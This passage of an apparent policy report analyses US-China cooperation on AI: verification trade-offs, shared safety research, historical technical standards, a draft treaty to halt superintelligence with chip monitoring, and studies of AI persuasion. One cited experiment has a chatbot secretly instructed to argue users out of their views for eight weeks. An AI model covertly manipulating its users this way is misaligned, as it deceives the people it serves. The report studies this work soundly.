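If rivals want to go beyond principles and limit what each side builds, each needs a way to catch the other cheating. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this need is the main obstacle to arms control, because monitoring strong enough to catch cheating often exposes a state to attack. An inspector who confirms that a country has only 100 missiles may also find out where they are. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power competition before the Second World War, and the Cold War.

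An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reveal cheating and still be safe. Suppose inspectors must see at least 70% of an AI lab's training records to have a good chance of finding a secret project, but the lab's government thinks a rival that saw more than 50% could copy the lab's best model. No level of inspection would satisfy both sides. If the government thought anything up to 80% was safe, the two sides could agree on a figure between 70% and 80%.

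In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe applied this reasoning to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They argued that if outsiders cannot easily tell the two uses apart, they need to inspect more to find a violation. If the technology is also used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, each inspection reveals more secrets. Arms control is hardest when both are true, as they seem to be for AI. The same data centre can run a bank's chatbot and train a military targeting system, so an inspector checking how it is used may have to look at both the bank's data and the army's.

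In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) also compared AI with earlier nuclear, biological and chemical arms control, and judged that AI offered worse conditions for cooperation on most of eight dimensions. The paper's index of how hard problems are to solve collectively ranked transformative AI above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. The scores rest on one researcher's judgement, so they are more useful for identifying obstacles than for measuring them. Dasdan gives the example of the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly expanded production while diplomats elsewhere discussed rules for such weapons. But countries fighting for survival are an extreme case, and peacetime rivals have more room to hold back.

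Rivals can also agree on limits without inspections, but the Soviet Union continued a secret biological weapons programme after joining such a ban.

Coe and Vaynman's argument weakens the case for binding limits more than the case for broad principles, which need no inspectors. It may also explain why rivals so often stop at principles. The argument challenges Keohane and Martin's claim that institutions make states safer by supplying information, since a state that knows more about its rival does not have to prepare for the worst. The same information could help that state plan an attack. Whether more openness calms a rivalry therefore depends on what it reveals. Advance notice of a military exercise gives away little compared with a copy of a model's internal settings, which gives away nearly everything.

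### What a warning gives away

Sharing knowledge of AI's risks raises a similar problem, because explaining a danger can reveal a capability. A rival learns nothing from being told that AI can imitate voices. It would be much more useful to anyone trying to prevent an accidental war if a state disclosed that its duty officers took six minutes to recognise a forged order from their commander. But this would also reveal that the state's researchers can make a convincing forgery, and that an attacker would have six minutes to use one.

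A warning about persuasion has the same drawback. To convince a sceptical government that chatbots can shift votes, researchers would need to show which methods worked, on whom and by how much. A government planning an influence campaign could use those results as a guide.

Officials will therefore tend to share the general part of what they know and withhold the details. This would make texts vague even if the listener trusted every word, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model vagueness arises because the listener suspects the expert of lying.

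The difficulty is smaller when a risk is already public or a defence is easier to share than the attack it counters. The two governments could agree that commanders must confirm any unusual order through a second channel, without telling each other how well their forgeries work. They could also report that a test had failed without publishing the test.

### Principles aimed at a rival

Governments may also write principles to restrict a rival or attract allies. Mearsheimer's general view was that powerful states shape institutions to keep or increase their share of power. With AI, a government can do this by proposing a rule that it already follows and its rival does not. A principle of open access to technology would require little of China and would weaken American controls on chips. A principle that AI must respect democratic values would require China to change more than the United States.

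*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes officials from both countries speaking this way. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs". At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, warned European allies against working with authoritarian regimes on the technology. Both men raised real concerns about AI's military uses while also urging other countries to take a side.

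A principle promoted for selfish reasons can still be useful. Poorer countries that want access to AI can quote China's language on openness back to China, and the United States may face awkward questions if it breaks safety principles it campaigned for. Competition for allies can also bring those countries training and equipment they would not otherwise get. This competition is less likely to help the two rivals understand each other, because officials who expect a trap in every clause will look for it before they think about the risk.

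### Whether racing makes a country safer

The objections so far concern the rivalry's effect on principles and leave the rivalry itself unquestioned. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, questions whether racing serves a country's security at all. The criticism is aimed at the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

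Abiri finds this belief in both countries. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. OpenAI and Google cited the race with China to argue against state-level AI laws. The Chinese evidence is more mixed. In July 2023, Beijing dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, and scholars suggest that competition was one reason. But Beijing kept its security assessments and strict content rules. Abiri agrees with the sceptics that the race framing reduces international efforts to weak statements of principle, and attributes some of the framing's appeal to companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

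The case for giving up safety rules needs three things to be true. A lead must last, regulation must slow a country down, and the extra speed must make it safer overall. Abiri disputes all three:

- **A lasting lead.** The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its safety rules would have bought a lead of a few months.
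- **The cost of rules.** Some companies report that clear rules make development easier, and uncertainty about who is liable for harm can hold back investment. Abiri also argues that environmental standards for cars helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.
- **Net security.** Without rules, a country is more exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, to AI-assisted biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control.

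The evidence for the first point is the most concrete, though a gap in test scores is not a gap in military power. A country with more chips could run many more copies of an equally good model. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might be decisive. On the second point, companies have reasons to praise rules that suit them, and the experience of carmakers may not apply to an industry that releases new products every few months.

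If Abiri is right about the first and third points, governments have misjudged the payoffs of racing. In 2026, leaders were still talking about winning the race. Suppose that a lead in AI disappears so fast that a state racing alone gains 2 and its rival loses 2, instead of 10 each. Even if k is 0.5, racing against a restrained rival is now the better choice only if *p* is below 0.04, and racing against a racing rival only if it is below 0.08. At *p* = 0.15, where the larger prize made both states race, each would now hold back whatever the other did. Neither would need a declaration to make it slow down, but each would still want its rival to learn how small the prize was, because a rival that raced by mistake could cause a disaster for both.

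## The case for technical cooperation or binding limits instead

Some people who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI doubt that broad principles are the way to do it. Many of them would start with narrow technical work, such as a common way to report accidents, because engineers can do this without settling political disputes. Others think AI is dangerous enough to need binding limits, with inspectors to verify compliance.

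### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for safety research that two rivals could do together without harming their own security. They considered four risks:

- The work could make the most advanced AI more powerful everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
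- It could expose secrets about other things, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival's researchers a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then applied these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's chips and security | Check only facts that both sides have agreed to disclose |
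| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government bends the rules to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | A shared computer cluster for safety research | The rival misuses the cluster or tampers with it | Share general testing software |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | Test for false or biased answers |

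Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not rule anything out. Evaluations are sensitive because testers must get a model's best performance out of it to learn the worst it can do, and the techniques for doing so are valuable in themselves. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models.

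A verification method usually confirms something the developer has already stated, so it can reveal very little. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other fly unarmed observation planes over their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had fixed in advance. AI inspections might similarly avoid exposing too much by using a device that reports only the total computing power a lab has used, which might let inspectors catch cheating without seeing the lab's training records. Governments are more likely to trust such a device if their own engineers helped design it. However, building it into a chip would take detailed knowledge of the chip, which neither side may want to share.

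Some verification methods can help detect forged evidence. Developers can put a hidden mark, called a watermark, in the images and text their models produce, and a common standard would let officials in each country recognise material from the other's models. This would help against forgeries by ordinary users of those models, but not against an intelligence agency, which would leave the watermark out of a fake recording.

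RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends more caution, suggesting that it may be safer for the United States to avoid technical matters and work with China on risk management procedures and incident reporting. That would keep the protocols but drop joint research on verification.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperating in each area but left the benefits to later research. An area may be safe to share only because it matters little. For example, two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident but never report any. Technical risks also may not be the main obstacle to cooperation. American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to the same paper, while their governments have cooperated much less.

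### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that stop anyone setting off a weapon without the right code. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a nuclear war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The United States also shared the basic designs.

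In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this and other cases of American help with nuclear safety and security, and argued that more complex technology takes more trust to share. The early locks were little more than combination locks, so Americans could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked. Later versions were part of a weapon's electronics and could disable it after too many wrong codes. Helping another country build one would have meant discussing the weapon's design. Engineers also learn much of this work by practice, and they can pass on that knowledge only by working closely with the other side.

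China's experience fits the argument. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety that was eager to catch up when contacts began after the political opening of the early 1970s. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to share the locks with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did exchange ideas about guarding nuclear material, but the exchanges ended late in the decade amid accusations of Chinese spying.

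American and Russian weapons scientists did much more together in the 1990s, including work on complex systems for protecting nuclear material. Some of them already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured one of the other's nuclear tests. RAND similarly concludes from the history of the locks that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later.

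Such cases are few, though, and trust is hard to separate from the state of the rivalry. Russia in the 1990s was poor, on fairly good terms with Washington and short of money to guard its nuclear sites. The United States had less reason to worry about relative gains with Russia then than it has with China today.

AI safety techniques often resemble the later locks more than the early ones, because many of them are closely tied to what makes a model useful. Bucknall and colleagues mention training on human feedback, which developers use to make models safer but also improves their performance. Other ideas are as simple as the early locks. One government could tell another in a sentence that two people should have to approve giving an AI system control of a power grid.

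Like a broad principle, the original transfer needed no treaty or joint laboratory, because the most useful thing the Americans shared was the idea that such a lock was possible and worth having. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, although it is unclear how much the American hint influenced this.

Contacts between experts can outlast official ones. According to NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has derailed official talks between the United States and China on nuclear security. But experts from both countries met again in July 2026, at a centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

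### Sharing the radio spectrum

Technical standards also test the idea that engineers can agree where politicians cannot. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began in 1865, when a group of mostly European states agreed on how to send telegrams across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it throughout the Cold War, when one of its main jobs was to prevent radio interference.

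Two strong transmitters on the same frequency can drown each other out. ITU members therefore divided the spectrum into bands for uses such as shipping, aviation and broadcasting. A country that wanted to use a frequency across borders notified a board in Geneva, which checked whether the new station was likely to interfere with existing ones and entered it in an international register. In 1963, six years after the first satellite, the members met to set aside frequencies for use in space.

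The rivals needed little trust to make this work. Anyone with a receiver can hear a transmitter on the wrong frequency, and a country can follow the rules without telling anyone what its messages mean.

The rules failed where one side wanted interference. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio broadcasts to its people, with some pauses, from 1948 to 1988. ITU rules forbade harmful interference, but the organisation could not punish a member for causing it. Western governments defended the broadcasts as free information, while Soviet leaders saw them as hostile propaganda. Decades of successful work on frequencies did not settle this dispute, which is the closest of the cases here to today's information risks.

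### A docking system for two rivals

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit. Earlier docking systems had paired a probe on one craft with a cone-shaped socket on the other, so two craft with probes could not dock. For the joint mission, engineers from both countries developed an *androgynous* system, in which both craft carried the same kind of ring with three guide plates and either could take the active part. The active craft extended its ring towards the other, the plates slid between each other, and latches caught. It then pulled its ring back until the two hulls met, and hooks closed to make an airtight seal.

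Edward and Linda Ezell tell the story in *The Partnership* (1978), NASA's official history of the mission. The two teams had to agree on the parts that touched, such as the size of the rings and the position of the latches, but neither had to hand over the design of its spacecraft. Each built its own machinery behind those parts. The Americans absorbed the shock of contact with hydraulic cylinders, and the Soviets used gears and electric brakes. The teams tested scale models together in Moscow and then full-sized ones in Houston.

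The two spacecraft also had different cabin atmospheres, with pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure in Apollo and ordinary air in Soyuz. NASA built a connecting module that served as an airlock, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz so that the crews could pass through faster.

Relations between the two countries soon worsened, and no American craft docked with a Soviet one again before the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet engineers still developed the docking design further for their space shuttle and the Mir space station. American shuttles used a version of it to dock with Mir from 1995 and later with the International Space Station. Parts of it went into a public docking standard in 2010, and China's docking system closely resembles it.

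The project had political backing from the start. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement for it at the Moscow summit of May 1972, when both governments wanted better relations. So the engineers were following the politicians, and their success did not keep relations from getting worse.

### The split over colour television

In the 1960s an ITU committee tried to choose a single colour television system for Europe and failed. The American system, NTSC, dated from 1953 and sent two colour signals at once, but transmission errors could turn faces green. The West German system, PAL, cancelled out these errors by reversing one of the signals on every other line. The French system, SECAM, avoided the problem by sending the two signals in turn.

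All three systems worked, but in March 1965, just before the committee met in Vienna, France and the Soviet Union agreed to cooperate on SECAM. Neither that meeting nor another in Oslo the next year produced a common choice. Most of Western Europe took PAL, while France, the Soviet Union and most Soviet allies took SECAM. In *The Politics of International Standards* (1979), Rhonda Crane traced the French position to industrial and political aims, including protecting French manufacturers.

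The result was tolerable for Europe because broadcasters converted programmes from one system to another and few families took their televisions abroad. East Germans with ordinary SECAM sets could still watch West German programmes, but in black and white.

### What made agreement possible

The three cases differ most in what each side stood to lose without a standard and in whether one side's design had to win.

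| Case | Without a common standard | Who gains more from one | Secrets it exposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio frequencies | Both sides' signals suffer | Countries that registered early | Few | Agreement, except on jamming |
| Docking | No joint mission | Neither | Few | Agreement |
| Colour television | Programmes need converting | The owner of the chosen system | Few | Split |

Colour television involved few military secrets, so a lack of secrets was not enough to secure agreement. Grieco's formula for relative gains helps to explain the split. Suppose a common standard is worth 10 to each of two states, and the state whose design they choose earns another 4 in licence fees. If they fail to agree, each keeps its own design and gets 3. A state that accepts its rival's design gets 10 while the rival gets 14, so the deal is worth 10 − 4*k* to it, where *k* is its sensitivity to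 the gap. It accepts if *k* is below 1.75.

Suppose converters are cheap, which cuts the value of a common standard from 10 to 4. Accepting the rival's design is worth only 4 − 4k, and the state accepts only if *k* is below 0.25, so even allies might refuse. With a joint design like the docking ring, neither side earns the extra 4, so both accept at any *k* as long as the standard is worth more than 3.

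These standards also had an advantage that many AI safety standards lack. Once two countries have built matching docking rings, neither gains by secretly changing the size of its own. But a company can save time by skipping a safety test and its model will still run, so rivals could agree on how to test models and still be tempted to skip the tests. Similarly, the need for compatibility gives countries a reason to use a common file format for incident reports without giving them a reason to report embarrassing incidents.

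### AI standards in ISO and IEC

The United States and China already write AI standards together. They do so in SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish standards for industries around the world. Delegates proposed SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok, Russia, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, under an American chair. An early membership list from ISO/IEC JTC 1 includes 22 participating countries, among them the United States, China and Russia.

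According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts by 2025. It had published 40 standards and related documents and was working on 61 more. Wael William Diab, an American, still chairs it, and ISO lists the American standards institute, ANSI, as its secretariat. A Chinese expert leads the working group on computing methods, an American leads the one on data, and Irish experts lead those on basic concepts and on trustworthiness.

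Some of the work shares the aims of the broad principles. In April 2023, for example, the members agreed to vote on a project to write guidance for human oversight of AI systems. One newer project covers the reporting of AI incidents, the kind of topic RAND thought safest. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI, and outside auditors can certify organisations that meet it.

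Countries do compete for influence over these standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes China's extensive work at ISO and IEC as a key part of its effort to lead internationally on AI, and predicts that countries such as Canada and Japan will look for ways to counterbalance tensions between Washington and Beijing. International standards matter more because World Trade Organization rules require members to use them instead of domestic ones, so that countries cannot write rules to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say that this requirement has given China a pretext to impose ITU standards on foreign companies in China, when those standards suited Chinese companies, which had largely promoted them. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition. Such standards could add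 to a political risk by making mass surveillance easier to sell abroad.

But Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception and think that the most influential standards bodies still work well. Competition for posts also suggests that both governments expect the results to matter. Neither country has left SC 42, even during the dispute over chips.

Speed is a bigger problem. SC 42 took more than three years to produce ISO/IEC 42001, from approving the project in October 2020 to publishing the standard in December 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a proposal for government AI safety institutes to write standards themselves, since their expertise would let them work faster, although other countries might see the results as less legitimate.

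The subject matter is also limited. The business plan lists work on data quality, bias, audits, testing and health care, but nothing on election manipulation or crises between states. Companies can agree on how to measure the quality of training data because they all want good data, but the United States and China have no similar common interest in how to run or detect a covert influence campaign.

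### Standards with a penalty

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a new international organisation that would certify countries whose regulators met minimum standards for civilian AI. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries advanced chips. Uncertified countries would lose customers, which would give them a reason to comply that a safety standard alone does not provide. International bodies for civil aviation and shipping work in partly similar ways.

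The proposal also removes the need for foreign inspectors to enter the leading laboratories. The organisation would audit each country's regulator, and the regulator would deal with the companies. That protects secrets, but each rival would have to rely on the other's regulator to be honest.

The threat would probably work better on smaller countries than on the United States or China, which have huge markets of their own and already restrict trade with each other. The scheme also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues would start it only once countries agreed enough on minimum standards. They recommended more dialogue to reach that point, and supporters of shared principles see encouraging such dialogue as one purpose of those principles.

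### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and try to bring in every other country.

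The draft limits how many calculations a developer can use to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The ban would start at a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold at which South Korean rules and a Chinese framework apply special scrutiny. Some models that existed in 2025 were already above the ban's limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴.

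To enforce the ban, the parties would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are common AI chips from the American company Nvidia, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The limit is low because even small clusters can reach the banned level if they run long enough.

| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|
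| 100,000 | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |
| 1 | 32 years |

To find hidden chips, the parties would use satellites, which can spot data centres with more than 10,000 of these chips by their size, heat and power lines. For smaller clusters, investigators would rely more on sales records, whistleblowers and visits. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips in monitored facilities, at least until engineers develop tamper-proof devices to do part of the inspectors' work. Parties could punish a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force to stop a project.

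The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Without these restrictions, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, close to the level that needs no monitoring.

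The draft treaty answers some of the objections to broad principles, because each side would commit to a real sacrifice and the other could check that it complied. But it runs into the full problem that Coe and Vaynman identified, since foreign inspectors would have access to the most valuable computers in both countries. Scher and colleagues accept that secrets could leak and that the treaty would give up the American lead, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and impose costs on industry. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks.

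Nuclear history suggests that recognising a danger may not be enough to make rival states cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. In one account that Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

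Both sides could be suspicious of the draft AI treaty. It would let countries keep using existing models but stop them from training stronger ones. The country that is behind might think the treaty locks in the leader's advantage, while the leader might object to giving up a race it expects to win.

### Six stages, starting with a declaration

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign such a treaty soon. They wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They therefore sketched one possible path to it, which they call hypothetical and do not present as a recommendation:

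1. The two heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids and election systems. Both countries start to track chips and study ways to verify limits.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other about their most important AI systems and where their data centres are, and they give notice of large training runs.
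3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to check how each side is using its chips.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They put the solutions into practice and build superintelligence under common safeguards.

A shared declaration is thus part of the path even for people who think only a verified ban would be enough. The stage-one declaration is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration because it names targets that neither side may attack first. It also covers a political risk that the 2023 and 2024 texts left out, which is that an attack on election systems could decide who governs a country.

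Still, a government planning such an attack would have good reason to sign. Its rival might struggle to prove who was behind an attack, let alone that AI had carried it out. The second stage is a better test of intentions, because each side could compare the other's list of data centres with its own satellite images. If a government signed the declaration and then left a large data centre off its list, the other side would have a good chance of finding out before it agreed to any limits.

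## Whether rival states fear the same political and information risks

A promise not to attack a rival's elections is harder to keep than a promise not to build AI that nobody can control, because such AI could harm the country that built it, whereas a covert attack on an election harms only the target. A government may therefore understand both dangers but want to prevent only uncontrollable AI.

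### Dangers to both states and dangers to one

The risks that rivals discuss fall into two groups, according to who would suffer.

| Risk | Who might cause it | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over an AI system | Either state, or a company in it | Both |
| Attacks by terrorists or criminals who use AI | A group hostile to either state or both | Either or both |
| Accidental war | Either state, or an outsider | Both |
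| Covert influence | One state | The other |
| Forged evidence | One state | The other |
| Election interference | One state | The other |

The first three are *shared risks* and the last three are *inflicted risks*. Some cases can belong to either group, depending on who acts. A government that forges a recording to disgrace a rival's general inflicts a risk, but a similar forgery by a criminal gang is a shared risk because it could draw both governments into a war that neither wanted.

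The risk of concentrated power fits neither group well. A ruler who can use AI to replace disloyal officials may see concentrated power as a benefit, and a foreign government may not care. Citizens have the most to fear from it, but they do not negotiate international agreements.

### The dispute over "information security"

Governments also disagree about what an information risk is. In September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct for "information security", which appears in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011* (2011). States that joined would promise not to use information technology for aggression or to spread "information weapons". They would also help each other curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment".

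The code covers much more than *cybersecurity*, which usually means protecting computers, networks and data from attack. A virus that shut down a power station would violate the code, but a foreign news site that exposed a corrupt minister might also violate it if the minister's government decided that the story undermined stability. Soviet leaders had viewed Western radio broadcasts as much the same kind of threat. The code protected the freedom to find and spread information, but only "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations", so a government could narrow that freedom by passing a law.

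In *China and Information vs. Cyber Security*, Segal quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman who called information and internet security "a common challenge facing all countries". But Western governments suspected a plan to censor opponents online, according to CPO Magazine, while Russia and China thought the United States and its allies were using the existing rules to strengthen their own position.

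The sponsors, now joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a new version in the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015* (2015). McKune compared the two texts in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*. The sponsors had dropped the reference to the "spiritual and cultural environment" and replaced the general clause about undermining stability with one about inciting ethnic, racial or religious hatred. On free expression, they now cited a UN human rights treaty that allows legal restrictions necessary for purposes such as national security and public order. But they also added a promise not to use information technology to interfere in another state's internal affairs "with the aim of undermining their political, economic and social stability". Content could still count as an attack, but a government would now have to show the sender's intent.

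Kleinwächter (2015), in *UN code of conduct China-Russia*, a message to a mailing list on internet policy, estimated that 90% of the revised text was controversial, starting with the term "information security", which the sponsors had not defined. The General Assembly never adopted either version. Under one addition from 2015, states would voluntarily tell each other about their strategies and organisations for information security, to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. This is a *confidence-building measure*, which rivals can take without agreeing on which messages are harmful.

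### The same words in AI policy

China brought much of this thinking into its AI policy. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". It also said that anyone who supplies AI products to another country should "strictly abide by" that country's laws. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023* (2023) shows that China filed the initiative under several UN agenda headings, including the one it had used for the 2011 code.

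The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) starts from free speech and recommends deleting references to misinformation from the US government's main guide to managing AI risks. It says federal agencies should buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and government researchers should test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also complains that international bodies have produced too many vague "codes of conduct" that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values.

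The two governments can therefore use similar words for very different things.

| Subject | China's initiative, or the UN code it sponsored | The American plan |
|---|---|---|
| False information | A threat that states should oppose | A topic to remove from federal guidance on AI risk |
| Manipulation | Using AI to turn people against their country's social order | Building a political slant into a model |
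| Free expression | A right that national law can limit | A value to build into AI systems from the start |
| Foreign influence | Interference in a country's social system | Propaganda or hidden malicious behaviour in a rival's AI |

China and the United States could both sign a statement against "manipulating public opinion with AI", and each could then accuse the other's chatbots of violating it. If an American chatbot gave someone in China a full answer about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Chinese officials could call this interference and a breach of Chinese law. If a Chinese chatbot refused to answer the same question for someone in Ohio, American officials could call it censorship.

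The rival states' concerns are closer on forgery. The American plan includes measures to help courts detect fake audio, video and photographs. A forged document is also easier to define than a destabilising document, because officials can ask who made it without agreeing on whether its message is acceptable.

The two texts overlap more on shared risks, though not completely. The Chinese ministry wants AI to remain "under human control". The American plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, and it supports research on understanding and controlling AI, partly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. The Chinese text warns of misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals, while the American one covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Even here, the term "extreme forces"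 could cause trouble, since a government could apply it to peaceful opponents.

China and the United States differ more on accidental war. China asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI. The American plan called for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI while ensuring that it was secure and reliable. This does not prove that China fears an accident more, because a country that thinks it is behind in military technology also has a good reason to recommend prudence to everyone.

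### How persuasive AI is when people listen

The danger from covert influence depends on how persuasive AI is and how many people it can reach. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured its persuasiveness in four experiments, which involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, who helped choose the topics, were paid to research them and could win £1,000. A later experiment used professional canvassers.

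| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The AI models won largely by writing more. Their average reply was 294 words and came in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up. That would help a propagandist, who could use whatever claims were most convenient.

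However, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A foreign campaign would therefore probably do the most damage in the last days before a vote.

### What happens in ordinary use

Few foreign governments can get millions of voters to argue with a chatbot for 15 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a less demanding method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it.

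For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

| Treatment | Effect on a scale of three questions, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
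|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from no effect, mainly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it do so. The researchers had tried to increase these opportunities with measures such as paying people to have ten conversations a week and adding economic news and suggested topics partway through. The mentions were also short, and people who probably received more of them did not change their minds more.

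The chatbot's owner could also lose users through covert persuasion. Participants in that group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This experiment is closest to the American worry about Chinese models, because it tested what the owner of a popular chatbot could do by changing its instructions. An owner who retrained the model to be more persuasive might have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues also point out that small effects can matter in a close election. But they expected even smaller effects on better-known or more divisive subjects. Outside auditors could also look for steering by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time.

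### What real campaigns have done

Most foreign campaigns do not control the chatbot their targets use, so they rely on fake accounts and publishers who do not know whom they are dealing with. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

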